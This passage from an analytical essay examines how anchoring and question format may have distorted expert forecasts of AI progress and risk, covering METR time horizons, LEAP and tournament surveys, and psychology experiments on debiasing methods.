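The spring 2026 LEAP panelists also had a reference number that went out of date, the 1.5-hour record on METR's time horizon. METR measures how long skilled professionals take to complete a set of software tasks, then has an AI model attempt each task several times. It fits a curve of how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80% time horizon as the task length at which that curve reaches 80%.

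METR's new result of 3 hours and 6 minutes came out on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The median year-end forecasts reported by the Forecasting Research Institute were only slightly higher, at 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters.

Those medians are close to what a forecaster would get by trusting the baseline and following the long-run trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If they doubled every seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to almost 3.5 hours by 31 December. The same trend starting from the May result gives nearly 7 hours. The outdated baseline alone could therefore have halved the forecasts, even if no panelist anchored.

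The choice of trend matters about as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. At that rate, even a time horizon starting from the old baseline of 1.5 hours would exceed 6 hours by the end of the year.

Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that the baseline wasn't the only problem. Panelists predicted when an AI model would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. At the long-run growth rate, the horizon would rise from 1.5 to 8 hours in about 17 months, by September 2027.

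The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Their year-end forecast implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months in 2026, but growing from 3.4 hours to 8 hours in 2030 implies that it then doubles only every two and a half to three years. Medians from separate questions don't have to describe any one person's view, and some panelists may have expected progress to slow sharply. But both forecasts started from the same outdated baseline, so it can't explain why the forecast for the later date was so much more cautious. People may have reasoned differently when asked for a date instead of a score.

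METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and each evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. The highest published result therefore describes the best model METR has finished testing, and a better one may already be in use. Panelists who knew this could have raised their estimate of the current level before forecasting the future one.

Forecasters can underestimate progress even when they start from a current score. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. She started from the current record of nearly 5 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised that to 24 because progress might have sped up. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By 5 March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low,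 and her new guess was more than 100 hours.

Her revision also shows why pass-through can exceed 1. The record had risen by a factor of about 2.5, so if she had kept her expected growth the same, her forecast would have moved from 24 hours to about 60. She went further because the jump, along with examples of AI agents completing much longer projects, convinced her that progress was faster than she had assumed. Members of the LEAP panel who saw the May result might have done the same.

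Individual time horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a consistent error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all models equally would matter little to a LEAP forecaster, because the baseline and the outcome would be off by the same proportion.

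An outdated score would matter more if METR changed the tasks between the forecast and the outcome. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the second half of the title describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. By extrapolation, the 80% horizon would have passed 9 hours by 20 November if it had kept doubling every four months after 8 May, which would make the 1.5-hour figure of little use in a survey today.

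AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, asking about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and closed it on 25 January. The forecasts cover all of 2026, so the final results will come only after the year ends. They will be a useful comparison because the organisers started with a December 2025 revenue estimate of about $30.5 billion, rather than one from the previous August.

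### The underestimates of 2022

Forecasters had underestimated AI well before these surveys. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether people who were accurate on short-term questions tended to share particular views about long-term risks.

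Thirty-eight of the questions had known outcomes by 2025. Three concerned language-model benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes.

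| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Participants could have given low probabilities like these because they anchored on the 2022 scores, expected progress to slow, underestimated how much companies would spend on larger models, or misjudged how well AI systems were already doing. The tournament didn't randomly vary the scores that participants saw, so we can't tell from its results which of these happened.

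The four outcomes are also not fully independent, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. Someone who failed to anticipate it would probably have been wrong on every question. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate demonstrations of a bias.

The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much change. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes. Superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, and specialists expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. These errors suggest that participants did not have a general habit of staying too close to present values.

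Many forecasters would have done well to stay close to present values. Across the resolved questions, individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

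## Do example probabilities, scenarios and earlier forecasts move estimates of AI risk and timelines?

Other numbers on the same form may influence estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 more than they influence benchmark forecasts. Forecasters can check a benchmark forecast within a year or two, but they get no such feedback to correct their extinction estimates.

### Five percent, or one in 15 million?

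In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among specialists, 0.38% among superforecasters and 2% among the graduates.

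In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the organisers changed the form to list ten events with their probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median for extinction from any cause this century was 1 in 15 million, lower than the listed chance of the newborn becoming president. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million. The two estimates had fallen by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

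We can't attribute this drop to anchoring, because the organisers changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time. They collected answers for only two of the four possible combinations:

| Answer format | No examples | Examples including rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percent | 5% | Not tested |
| 1 in X | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

The examples could have acted as anchors, but they could also have taught people how small the probabilities of very unlikely events are. A graduate who writes 5% to mean "very unlikely" may never have thought about this, and the lightning figure gives her a sense of scale. In that case, her second answer would be closer to what she believes.

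The format could have mattered even without the examples. To express 1 in 15 million as a percentage, a respondent must write 0.0000067%, which few people would think of doing. Commenters on the announcement disagreed about whether the format or the examples had mattered more. One expected the rare examples to have the larger effect and offered a small bet on it. Another expected the gap to persist with minimal examples, because 0.1% sounds like a low estimate while "one in a thousand" sounds like a high one. Someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" would then choose very different numbers in the two formats without changing their mind. This resembles Frederick and Mochon's account of anchoring, in which the number changes but the belief does not.

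Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to the four combinations of format (percentage or 1-in-X) and examples (shown or not shown). If the examples caused the drop, people should also give tiny estimates on a percentage form that lists the lightning risk as 0.0003%. If the format caused it, they should give tiny estimates on a 1-in-X form without examples. Keeping the 1-in-X format and changing only how rare the examples are would test for anchoring more directly. One commenter suggested using more likely events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the median estimate rose to 1 in 1,000 with those examples, that would show that the particular numbers had a large effect.

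The respondents' own earlier answers seem to have had little effect on their later ones. If most of the same people answered both surveys, they had already put the risk at around 5%, but their second estimates were far from that figure.

### Would experts shift as much?

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected tournament participants less than the public. Specialists mostly had settled views about these risks beforehand, and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages.

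The commenter who had raised the issue agreed but said that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new form lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI-caused extinction by a factor of 1,000, it would become about 1 in 260,000. If it lowered the specialists' 3% by a factor of 10,000, that would become about 1 in 330,000. Both drops would be far smaller than the one among the graduates, but few people would cite estimates that low as a reason to worry about AI.

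The effect of example probabilities depends largely on whether a specialist already has a number in mind. Someone who has been saying "3%" for years can give the same estimate in any format, such as 1 in 33. Someone with only a vague sense that the risk is low has to come up with a number on the spot, much as the graduates did. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members often discuss such probabilities, so many of them probably already had a number. A drop of several orders of magnitude is therefore less likely in this group, but we can infer little from this about machine learning researchers in general.

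The employee also said in 2023 that the institute had started a project on forecasting low probabilities. No comparison of the two forms among AI specialists or superforecasters appears to have come out since.

### Anchoring or wording?

Survey answers can change a great deal even when nobody supplies a different number. The clearest examples come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023.

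In one question, researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them received a list of future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave the probability that this would happen by each date. The other half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until it would be that likely to have happened. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had found differences in the same direction.

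Because AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, we can be confident that the format caused the difference. Anchoring may have contributed, because researchers who see "50 years" on a form may infer that the organisers consider such a long wait reasonable, whereas the other form has no dates. But the two groups also did different mental tasks, and people may find it hard to give a high probability to something that hasn't happened yet, whatever dates are on the form. To find out how much anchoring contributed, AI Impacts could keep the first format and give some researchers dates 5, 10 and 25 years away. If the implied date then moved closer, the printed years would be the cause of the shift.

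The same survey included a third method, which supplied no dates. Researchers estimated how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it, and Grace and colleagues extrapolated from their answers. The median projection was 19 years. This is close to the answer from the other format without dates, but the question concerned a single area of AI and the extrapolation didn't account for any acceleration, so the similarity doesn't show which format is more accurate.

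Two questions that sound almost the same produced an even larger gap. When answers from both formats were combined, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation is arguably a collection of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first.

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69-year gap. Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, researchers also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and for a job they named themselves as likely to be among the last automated. They could have anchored on those dates. However, someone who has just predicted that one of the last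 jobs will be automated in 2100 can't sensibly put the automation of all jobs much earlier, so a late date would be a valid conclusion from her own answer. In the preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may also have thought that automating "occupations" included physical work or required employers to adopt the machines.

The survey's 69-year wording effect therefore can't be used to estimate anchoring, because the two questions differed in more than a number.

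### The dispute over LEAP's slow scenario

The first LEAP survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours. It writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and can plan and book a week's family holiday. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. On average, experts gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one.

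In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the survey's slowest scenario already assumed a great deal of progress. Panelists couldn't choose a future in which AI stagnated or improved only modestly. Bouchard argued that this could anchor respondents, who would take the slowest scenario as the least progress anyone might reasonably expect. She pointed out that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

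One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He thought the panelists could understand this. He said the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities, and that other LEAP questions allowed for a wider range of outcomes. He added that people disagree about how much AI can already do, and that some had taken the opposite view to Bouchard's and said the slow scenario had already come true.

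Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers counted against a strong framing effect. If respondents had found the slow scenario wildly ambitious, they would presumably have given it much more than 28%. Bouchard replied that if they had given it 95%, people could have said that the respondents had seen through the framing. She is right that neither figure is evidence if both can count as reassurance, because we can't measure the effect of a set of options from answers to that set alone.

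"Anchoring" is a loose term here, since the scenarios describe abilities and contain few numbers, but they could influence respondents in much the same way as a printed number taken as a hint. Someone who isn't sure what to expect by 2030 may assume that the organisers put a normal amount of progress in the middle of the range. To test this, the organisers could give half of the panel a different slow scenario, in which AI barely improves after 2025, and keep the rapid scenario the same for everyone. If the share for rapid progress were lower in that half, the slow scenario would have influenced how people judged the rapid one.

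Events have since weakened Bouchard's claim that the slow scenario was extremely ambitious, at least for software. By early March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was about 12 hours, already longer than the scenario's eight-hour jobs. That estimate is uncertain, and METR's tasks may be tidier than real freelance work, but part of a scenario for the end of 2030 had arguably arrived nearly five years early. If the organisers reused the same text, its slowest option would partly describe the present.

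The answers are also hard to interpret because the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should one who is 99% sure. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities and corrected this after Bouchard and others complained. At least one superforecaster on the panel also misread the question. An experiment with different scenarios would therefore work better with a simpler question.

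### What panelists predicted nine months later

In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP also asked panelists to estimate how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (the "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists spread their probability across the levels, and the institute calculated each person's average.

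| Group | 2025 average | 2026 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point. The 74% could include people who changed their minds considerably, because one point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity. A superforecaster who moved from 7.5 to 8.4, for example, would be counted in that group.

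The levels that forecasters considered most likely changed more visibly. The share of experts who gave the highest probability to "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026.

In its account of the results, the institute doesn't say whether panelists saw their old answers before giving new ones. If they didn't, the old answers could have anchored them only if they remembered how they had spread their probability across the levels nine months and several surveys earlier. Some may have remembered roughly, but a stable belief would be a simpler explanation for a similar answer. If panelists did see their old answers, we couldn't distinguish a stable belief from anchoring or a wish to look consistent.

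About a quarter of participants changed their answers by more than a point, split fairly evenly between increases and decreases. We wouldn't expect this if old answers strongly influenced everyone. Some of these participants had presumably read different news, and others probably answered a vague question differently the second time.

The organisers could easily measure the effect of old answers by showing them to a random half of the panel the next time they repeat a question. If that half changed their estimates less on average, seeing the old answers would be the reason. The test wouldn't show which half was more accurate, though, since seeing old answers might also prevent careless swings.

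An earlier study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also followed the same AI researchers over time, comparing their answers about human-level AI in 2016 and 2019. It found a detectable change among the 22 who gave probabilities for fixed dates (p = 0.026), but not among the 27 who gave dates for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). Whether researchers seemed to have changed their minds therefore depended on the question format, though with groups this small, the difference between formats could easily be due to chance.

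Participants in the 2022 tournament had a financial incentive to persuade one another and could revise their forecasts as they debated, but few changed their minds. Anchoring on a first forecast could have caused this, but participants commenting on the results gave other reasons. One thought that other people had often written their notes in a hurry, and recalled forgetting most of the details by the time feedback arrived, usually more than a week later. Another commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

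### From hacking tasks to ransomware losses

Some researchers ask experts to turn benchmark results into estimates of real-world harm. This requires many linked judgements, so an early number could influence all the later ones. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts about ransomware attacks on small businesses. Their exercise was much larger than the earlier study in which experts estimated a single probability about malware.

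The researchers first estimated the risk in a world where attackers get no meaningful help from AI. They then asked how each part of that estimate would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task. The risk model had ten parts, including the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of completing each stage and the damage from a successful attack. Each part had five tasks of increasing difficulty, so an expert could face 50 sets of estimates, each with a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence. To reduce this workload, the researchers skipped any stage that attackers would complete at least 85% of the time without AI. The experts discussed their answers and then estimated again.

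Anchoring could affect this process at several points. The figure for a world without AI is a natural starting point for every estimate. Experts' answers for the easiest task could make their answers for harder ones lower. In the second round, experts could stay close to their first answers or move towards a colleague's.

Even a small anchoring effect could matter because the model multiplies its parts together. If anchoring on the figures without AI made each of ten parts 10% too low, the total risk would be about 35% of what it should be (0.9 to the tenth power). Random errors would partly cancel out, but anchoring on these figures would tend to push every part in the same direction.

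Murray and colleagues did not randomly vary the starting figures or the order of the tasks, so their procedure can't show how strong any of these effects were. Individual answers provide only hints. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave identical estimates for all five tasks, which could reflect complete anchoring on the first answer or a sincere belief that AI skill made no difference to that part of the attack.

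The experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily as the tasks became harder. That makes sense, because an AI system that can solve a hard task was supposed to be able to solve the easier ones too. But the experts saw all the task descriptions together, and Murray and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged steadily rising answers. Comparing experts who see all five tasks with experts who each see only one, and so have no previous answer to guide them, would show how much the answers depend on one another. Nine people are far too few for that comparison, and recruiting those nine meant approaching 43.

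This approach offers some protection against outdated scores. Experts estimate the harm from an AI system that can solve a given task, whether or not any system can solve it yet. When a better system comes out, the researchers can look up the estimate for a harder task without consulting the experts again. The study's "state of the art" risk figures used a Cybench score of 55%, and they were soon out of date because the best score had reached 82% by the end of 2025. The experts' judgements about harder tasks still applied. The figures for a world without AI still need separate checking, since they are based mostly on data from the preceding two or three years.

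### Do language models anchor?

Because expert time is expensive, Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were, on average, within 6 percentage points of the human experts'. Its quantity estimates, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than theirs, by as much as 70%.

The prompt included figures for a world without AI and required an initial estimate before the final one, so the model had at least two possible anchors. Anchoring on the no-AI figures would help explain why it predicted smaller increases in risk than the human experts did. But the experts had starting figures too, and the model may instead have rated AI as less useful to attackers than they did. We also don't know which estimates were more accurate.

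Unlike the human experts, the model sometimes predicted less extra risk from an AI system that could solve a harder task. This suggests its answers for easier tasks didn't constrain later ones much. However, the researchers used a different procedure for the model, so this isn't a fair comparison of how strongly people and language models anchor.

Direct tests of anchoring in language models give inconsistent results. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran the same basic experiment in 2,430 ways, using nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families. The variations included five estimation questions, three distances between the anchors and three ways of presenting them. Some prompts told the model to answer like a human, some offered it an incentive and some did neither. The anchoring index ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor,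 to above 1. Vaccaro gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for people.

A researcher could therefore choose three models from three companies, report human-like anchoring in all of them and appear to have a robust result, while another could choose equally reasonable settings and find no anchoring. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration of this problem and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor in general. The five questions also didn't involve forecasting AI progress. Anyone who uses a language model to forecast would need to test that model with the prompt and type of question they plan to use.

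A simple test for anchoring is to ask a model the same question many times with different reference numbers and compare the answers. Telling the model to ignore anchors doesn't replace this test. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt telling the model to make sure that "initial values or assumptions" don't influence its prediction. But the prompt supplies no anchor, so an improvement in accuracy wouldn't show whether the model had become better at resisting one.

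Murray and colleagues' simulated experts would be well suited to this test. Doubling the starting figures in half of the runs would be easy and would show how much of the increase carries over to the final risk estimate. The result would apply only to the simulated experts, but it would help readers decide how far to trust them.

### The missing trial

No published study appears to have randomly assigned AI experts different reference numbers for the same forecast. In the November 2025 reply to Bouchard, the LEAP author wrote that the panel was including tests of framing and of the survey environment, and that the institute would share more later. No results from those tests appear to be public as of early December 2026.

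The panel is large enough for a useful trial. The institute counted 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both the first and eighth surveys. A trial that split a group of that size in half would have about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.35 standard deviations, which is well below the average effect of 0.58 in the legal experiments that compared one anchor with none. It wouldn't reliably detect an effect of 0.2, like the one at the classic-car auction.

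LEAP already has, by accident, a suitable pair of reference numbers. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The form gave a figure of 2% for November 2024, from an economics paper. A later version of that paper gave an estimate of between 1.6% and 6.6%, and the institute adopted the midpoint, 4.1%, as the new baseline. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median expert forecast of 18% and describes it as roughly four times the current level. But the experts had seen the 2% figure, so any who started from it and answered 18% were predicting a ninefold increase.

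If every expert relied entirely on the old figure and would have forecast the same gain in log-odds from the new one, showing them the new figure would have raised the median forecast from 18% to about 31%. That difference is an upper limit on the error, because some experts may have known other estimates or reasoned directly about what work will look like in 2030. To measure how much of the difference the old figure caused, the institute could ask the question again, randomly show panelists either 2% or 4.1%, and tell everyone that researchers disagree about the figure. To separate anchoring from reasonable trust in the figure, it could show everyone 4.1% and also show a random half the old 2%, marked as revised.

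## Which countermeasures work when they are tested?

No published trial appears to have tested a countermeasure on people forecasting AI. The evidence comes from experiments on other estimates, such as the price of a used car, the score in a football match or the number of doctors in a town. Most used irrelevant anchors, but an old benchmark score can be useful evidence, so reducing its influence doesn't always improve a forecast.

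### Warnings

The simplest countermeasure is to tell people about anchoring and ask them to avoid it. This should work if people follow anchors because they are careless or mistake the anchors for hints. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested this on 408 students who knew little about the number of doctors in Charlottesville, Virginia. Students in the anchoring groups copied down an ID number, said whether the local phone book listed more or fewer doctors than that number, and then estimated how many it listed. A control group saw no ID number.

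Seven of the groups received a warning. Some warnings described the problem in general terms, while others explained that a large number would raise people's estimates, or named the ID number as the likely cause. Some students read the warning before they saw the ID number, and others read it after giving an estimate, which they could then change.

The control group's average estimate was 219 doctors. Three groups were warned before the comparison that a large number would raise their estimates, but they still averaged between 487 and 539. No warned group differed significantly from the unwarned anchored group. The warnings had some effect, since students who read one after answering lowered their estimates from an average of 745, but their revised estimates were still well above the control group's average.

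Wilson and colleagues point out that people have to know both the size and the direction of a bias to correct it. The students couldn't observe how much the ID number had shifted their answers, and they tended to underestimate its effect. Those who said it hadn't affected them at all gave an average answer of 365.

Warnings might work better when people supply the anchor themselves, such as a score a forecaster remembers. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argued that people adjust deliberately from their own starting points, so warnings and payment should help. They argued that numbers from someone else influence people mostly by bringing one-sided evidence to mind, which effort doesn't fix. Their two experiments supported this, but related findings have not replicated well. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in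 a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to replicate a later paper by the same researchers. One team found evidence against any effect of warnings on self-generated anchors, and the catalogue lists the other result as mixed.

### Payment for accuracy

Offering a prize for accuracy didn't detectably reduce anchoring in another experiment by Wilson and colleagues. In it, 58 students answered the question about doctors, and some of them knew that the most accurate answer would win dinner for two. The prize should have helped if people adjust too little because they can't be bothered to think further. Instead, it led students to think the anchor had influenced them less than it had influenced other people.

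*The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) offers an explanation for failures like this one. People often don't know which way to adjust from a number they are given, and many suspect they have already adjusted too far, so thinking harder may bring them back towards the anchor. When people were sure of the direction, a reason to be accurate did make them move further from the anchor, even when the experimenter had supplied it.

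Two later studies fit this account. In *Effects of Accuracy Motivation and Anchoring on Metacomprehension Judgment and Accuracy*, participants judged their own understanding after seeing that their peers had scored either 95% or 55%. An incentive moved their judgements further from the 95% figure but not from the 55% figure, where they were less certain which way to adjust.

A benchmark record can only stay the same or rise, so a forecaster who sees an old one knows which way to adjust. Paying for accuracy may therefore work better for benchmark forecasts than it did for estimates of the number of doctors in a phone book. It's less promising for the probability of an AI catastrophe, where an earlier estimate could be too high or too low and the organisers may never be able to tell who deserves the prize. However, the large metastudy found little or no benefit from paying people or from telling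 them which way to adjust. Moving a forecast further from an anchor also improves it only if the forecast was still too close to the anchor.

### Reasons why the number could be wrong

If an anchor works by bringing one-sided evidence to mind, people should be able to counter it by looking for evidence on the other side. Mussweiler and Strack tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel to each workplace and said he thought it should sell for about 2,800 Marks or, in other cases, 5,000. He asked whether that figure was too high or too low, then asked half of the experts what argued against it. Finally, he asked all of them what they thought the car was worth.

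| Request | Average after 2,800 Marks | Average after 5,000 Marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for reasons | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Reasons against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Listing reasons cut the gap by two-thirds. The anchoring index, calculated here with averages instead of medians, fell from 0.47 to 0.16.

With only 15 experts in each group, the true reduction could be much smaller or larger than the measured one. The experimenter also introduced his request by saying that a friend thought the price was too high (or too low), so some experts may just have adopted the friend's view. Experts who gave more reasons against the high price did tend to value the car lower, as we would expect if the reasons mattered, but the correlation was weak, and there was no clear relationship for the low price.

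Mussweiler and Strack then asked 31 students to estimate the chance that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. The students first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, which they believed had been chosen at random. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and the rest listed none. The arguments moved estimates in the expected direction whichever number the student had seen. But neither kind of argument significantly reduced the gap between the estimates of students who saw 20% and those who saw 80%.

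The two results are compatible, because each car expert argued against the figure he had heard, while each student argued for one side regardless of the anchor. Some students' arguments did oppose their anchor. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event gave estimates 0.26 standard deviations below the average, and those who saw 20% and argued for it gave estimates 0.12 above. The arguments more than cancelled the anchor, although each group had only about ten students.

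A trial on choosing suppliers is closer to the problem of a stale benchmark score, because the anchor was a supplier's past performance. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports that considering the opposite lowered ratings of a supplier's costs after a high anchor by about a third of a standard deviation. It had no detectable effect on service ratings. People's stated likelihood of using the supplier again fell from 73.5% to 68.2%. These effects are modest and statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

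### Asking for a whole distribution

In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) tested a change in how people give their estimates. In a preregistered experiment, 732 people in the United States estimated what double rooms in four-star hotels in central Rome had cost on a particular Saturday. Most first said whether the average price was higher or lower than either $134 or $546. Some then estimated the average directly. Others drew a histogram, dividing the prices among 16 bands from $0 to $799, and the researchers calculated the average from that.

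People who estimated the average directly gave a mean answer of $292 after the low anchor and $481 after the high anchor. For people who drew histograms, the means were $339 and $418. With histograms, the gap fell from $189 to $80, or by 58%, and the anchoring index (which uses medians) fell from 0.53 to 0.16.

The reduction is well established for this task, but the reason for it isn't. The *Pre-analysis plan* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2023) originally gave two reasons to expect it. The first was that drawing a distribution takes effort, which would leave less for anchoring. A July 2025 amendment withdrew this argument because earlier research indicates that people need effort to move away from an anchor, which implies that drawing would increase anchoring. The second reason, which remains, is that a single number has less influence on an answer that takes a different form. Alternatively,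 the histogram may have supplied a competing anchor. Its scale had $400 at the centre, and drawing moved the average answer towards $400 in both groups.

The anchors also narrowed the histograms. Their average standard deviation was $151 for people who had seen no anchor, $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one. The high anchor also removed most of the long tail of expensive rooms. So a reference number could make forecasters overconfident even if it barely moved their central estimate.

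An AI survey would use distributions differently. The participants were describing the many prices that hotels in Rome charge on the same night. A benchmark will have only one best score at the end of next year, so a forecaster's histogram would describe her uncertainty about a single number. She could easily choose a point estimate first, influenced by the old score, and then build the histogram around it.

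### Writing down an estimate first

If someone commits to an answer before seeing a reference number, the number can't have affected that first answer. This is true whatever causes anchoring. However, researchers have mostly used this sequence to measure anchoring rather than to reduce it.

*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes the method. People answer a set of general-knowledge questions, such as how many babies are born each day in France. They later compare each quantity with an anchor, which the researchers calculate by multiplying the person's own first answer by a number between 0.2 and 1.8, and then answer again. The measure is how much of the distance to the anchor they have covered:

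shift = (second estimate − first estimate) / (anchor − first estimate)

Suppose a forecaster writes 80%, sees an old record of 40%, and changes her answer to 74%. Her shift is (74 − 80) / (40 − 80), or 0.15.

Asking people the same question before and after they see an anchor shows how far each person moves, which comparing groups does not. But people also change their answers for no particular reason when they are asked twice. The researchers discarded shifts below 0 and above 1, about 13% of the total, and dropping the negative ones could make random changes look like anchoring. A group that answered twice without seeing an anchor would show how much answers change anyway. To test whether committing to an answer first protects people from the anchor, researchers would also need a group that saw the anchor before answering.

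The Rome experiment provides some indirect evidence that first answers persist. Every participant both estimated the average and drew a histogram. When the estimate came first, the anchoring in it fully accounted for the anchoring in the histogram. A first answer made without an anchor might persist just as strongly. That would protect a forecaster from an outdated score, but it could also make her too slow to accept a correct one.

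### Many random starting values

If people go wrong by starting from a single number, one remedy is to give them many. Matthew Welsh and colleagues built a computer program that does this, called MOLE (More-Or-Less Elicitation). It shows a person two random values from a wide range and asks which is closer to the truth and how confident they are. If they are certain, the program removes everything beyond the rejected value from the range. It repeats this ten times with new pairs.

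Each choice produces an estimate between the two values. If the values are 100 and 200, the estimate is 150 for a person who can't decide and 110 for a person who is 90% confident in 100. The final answer is the average of the ten estimates.

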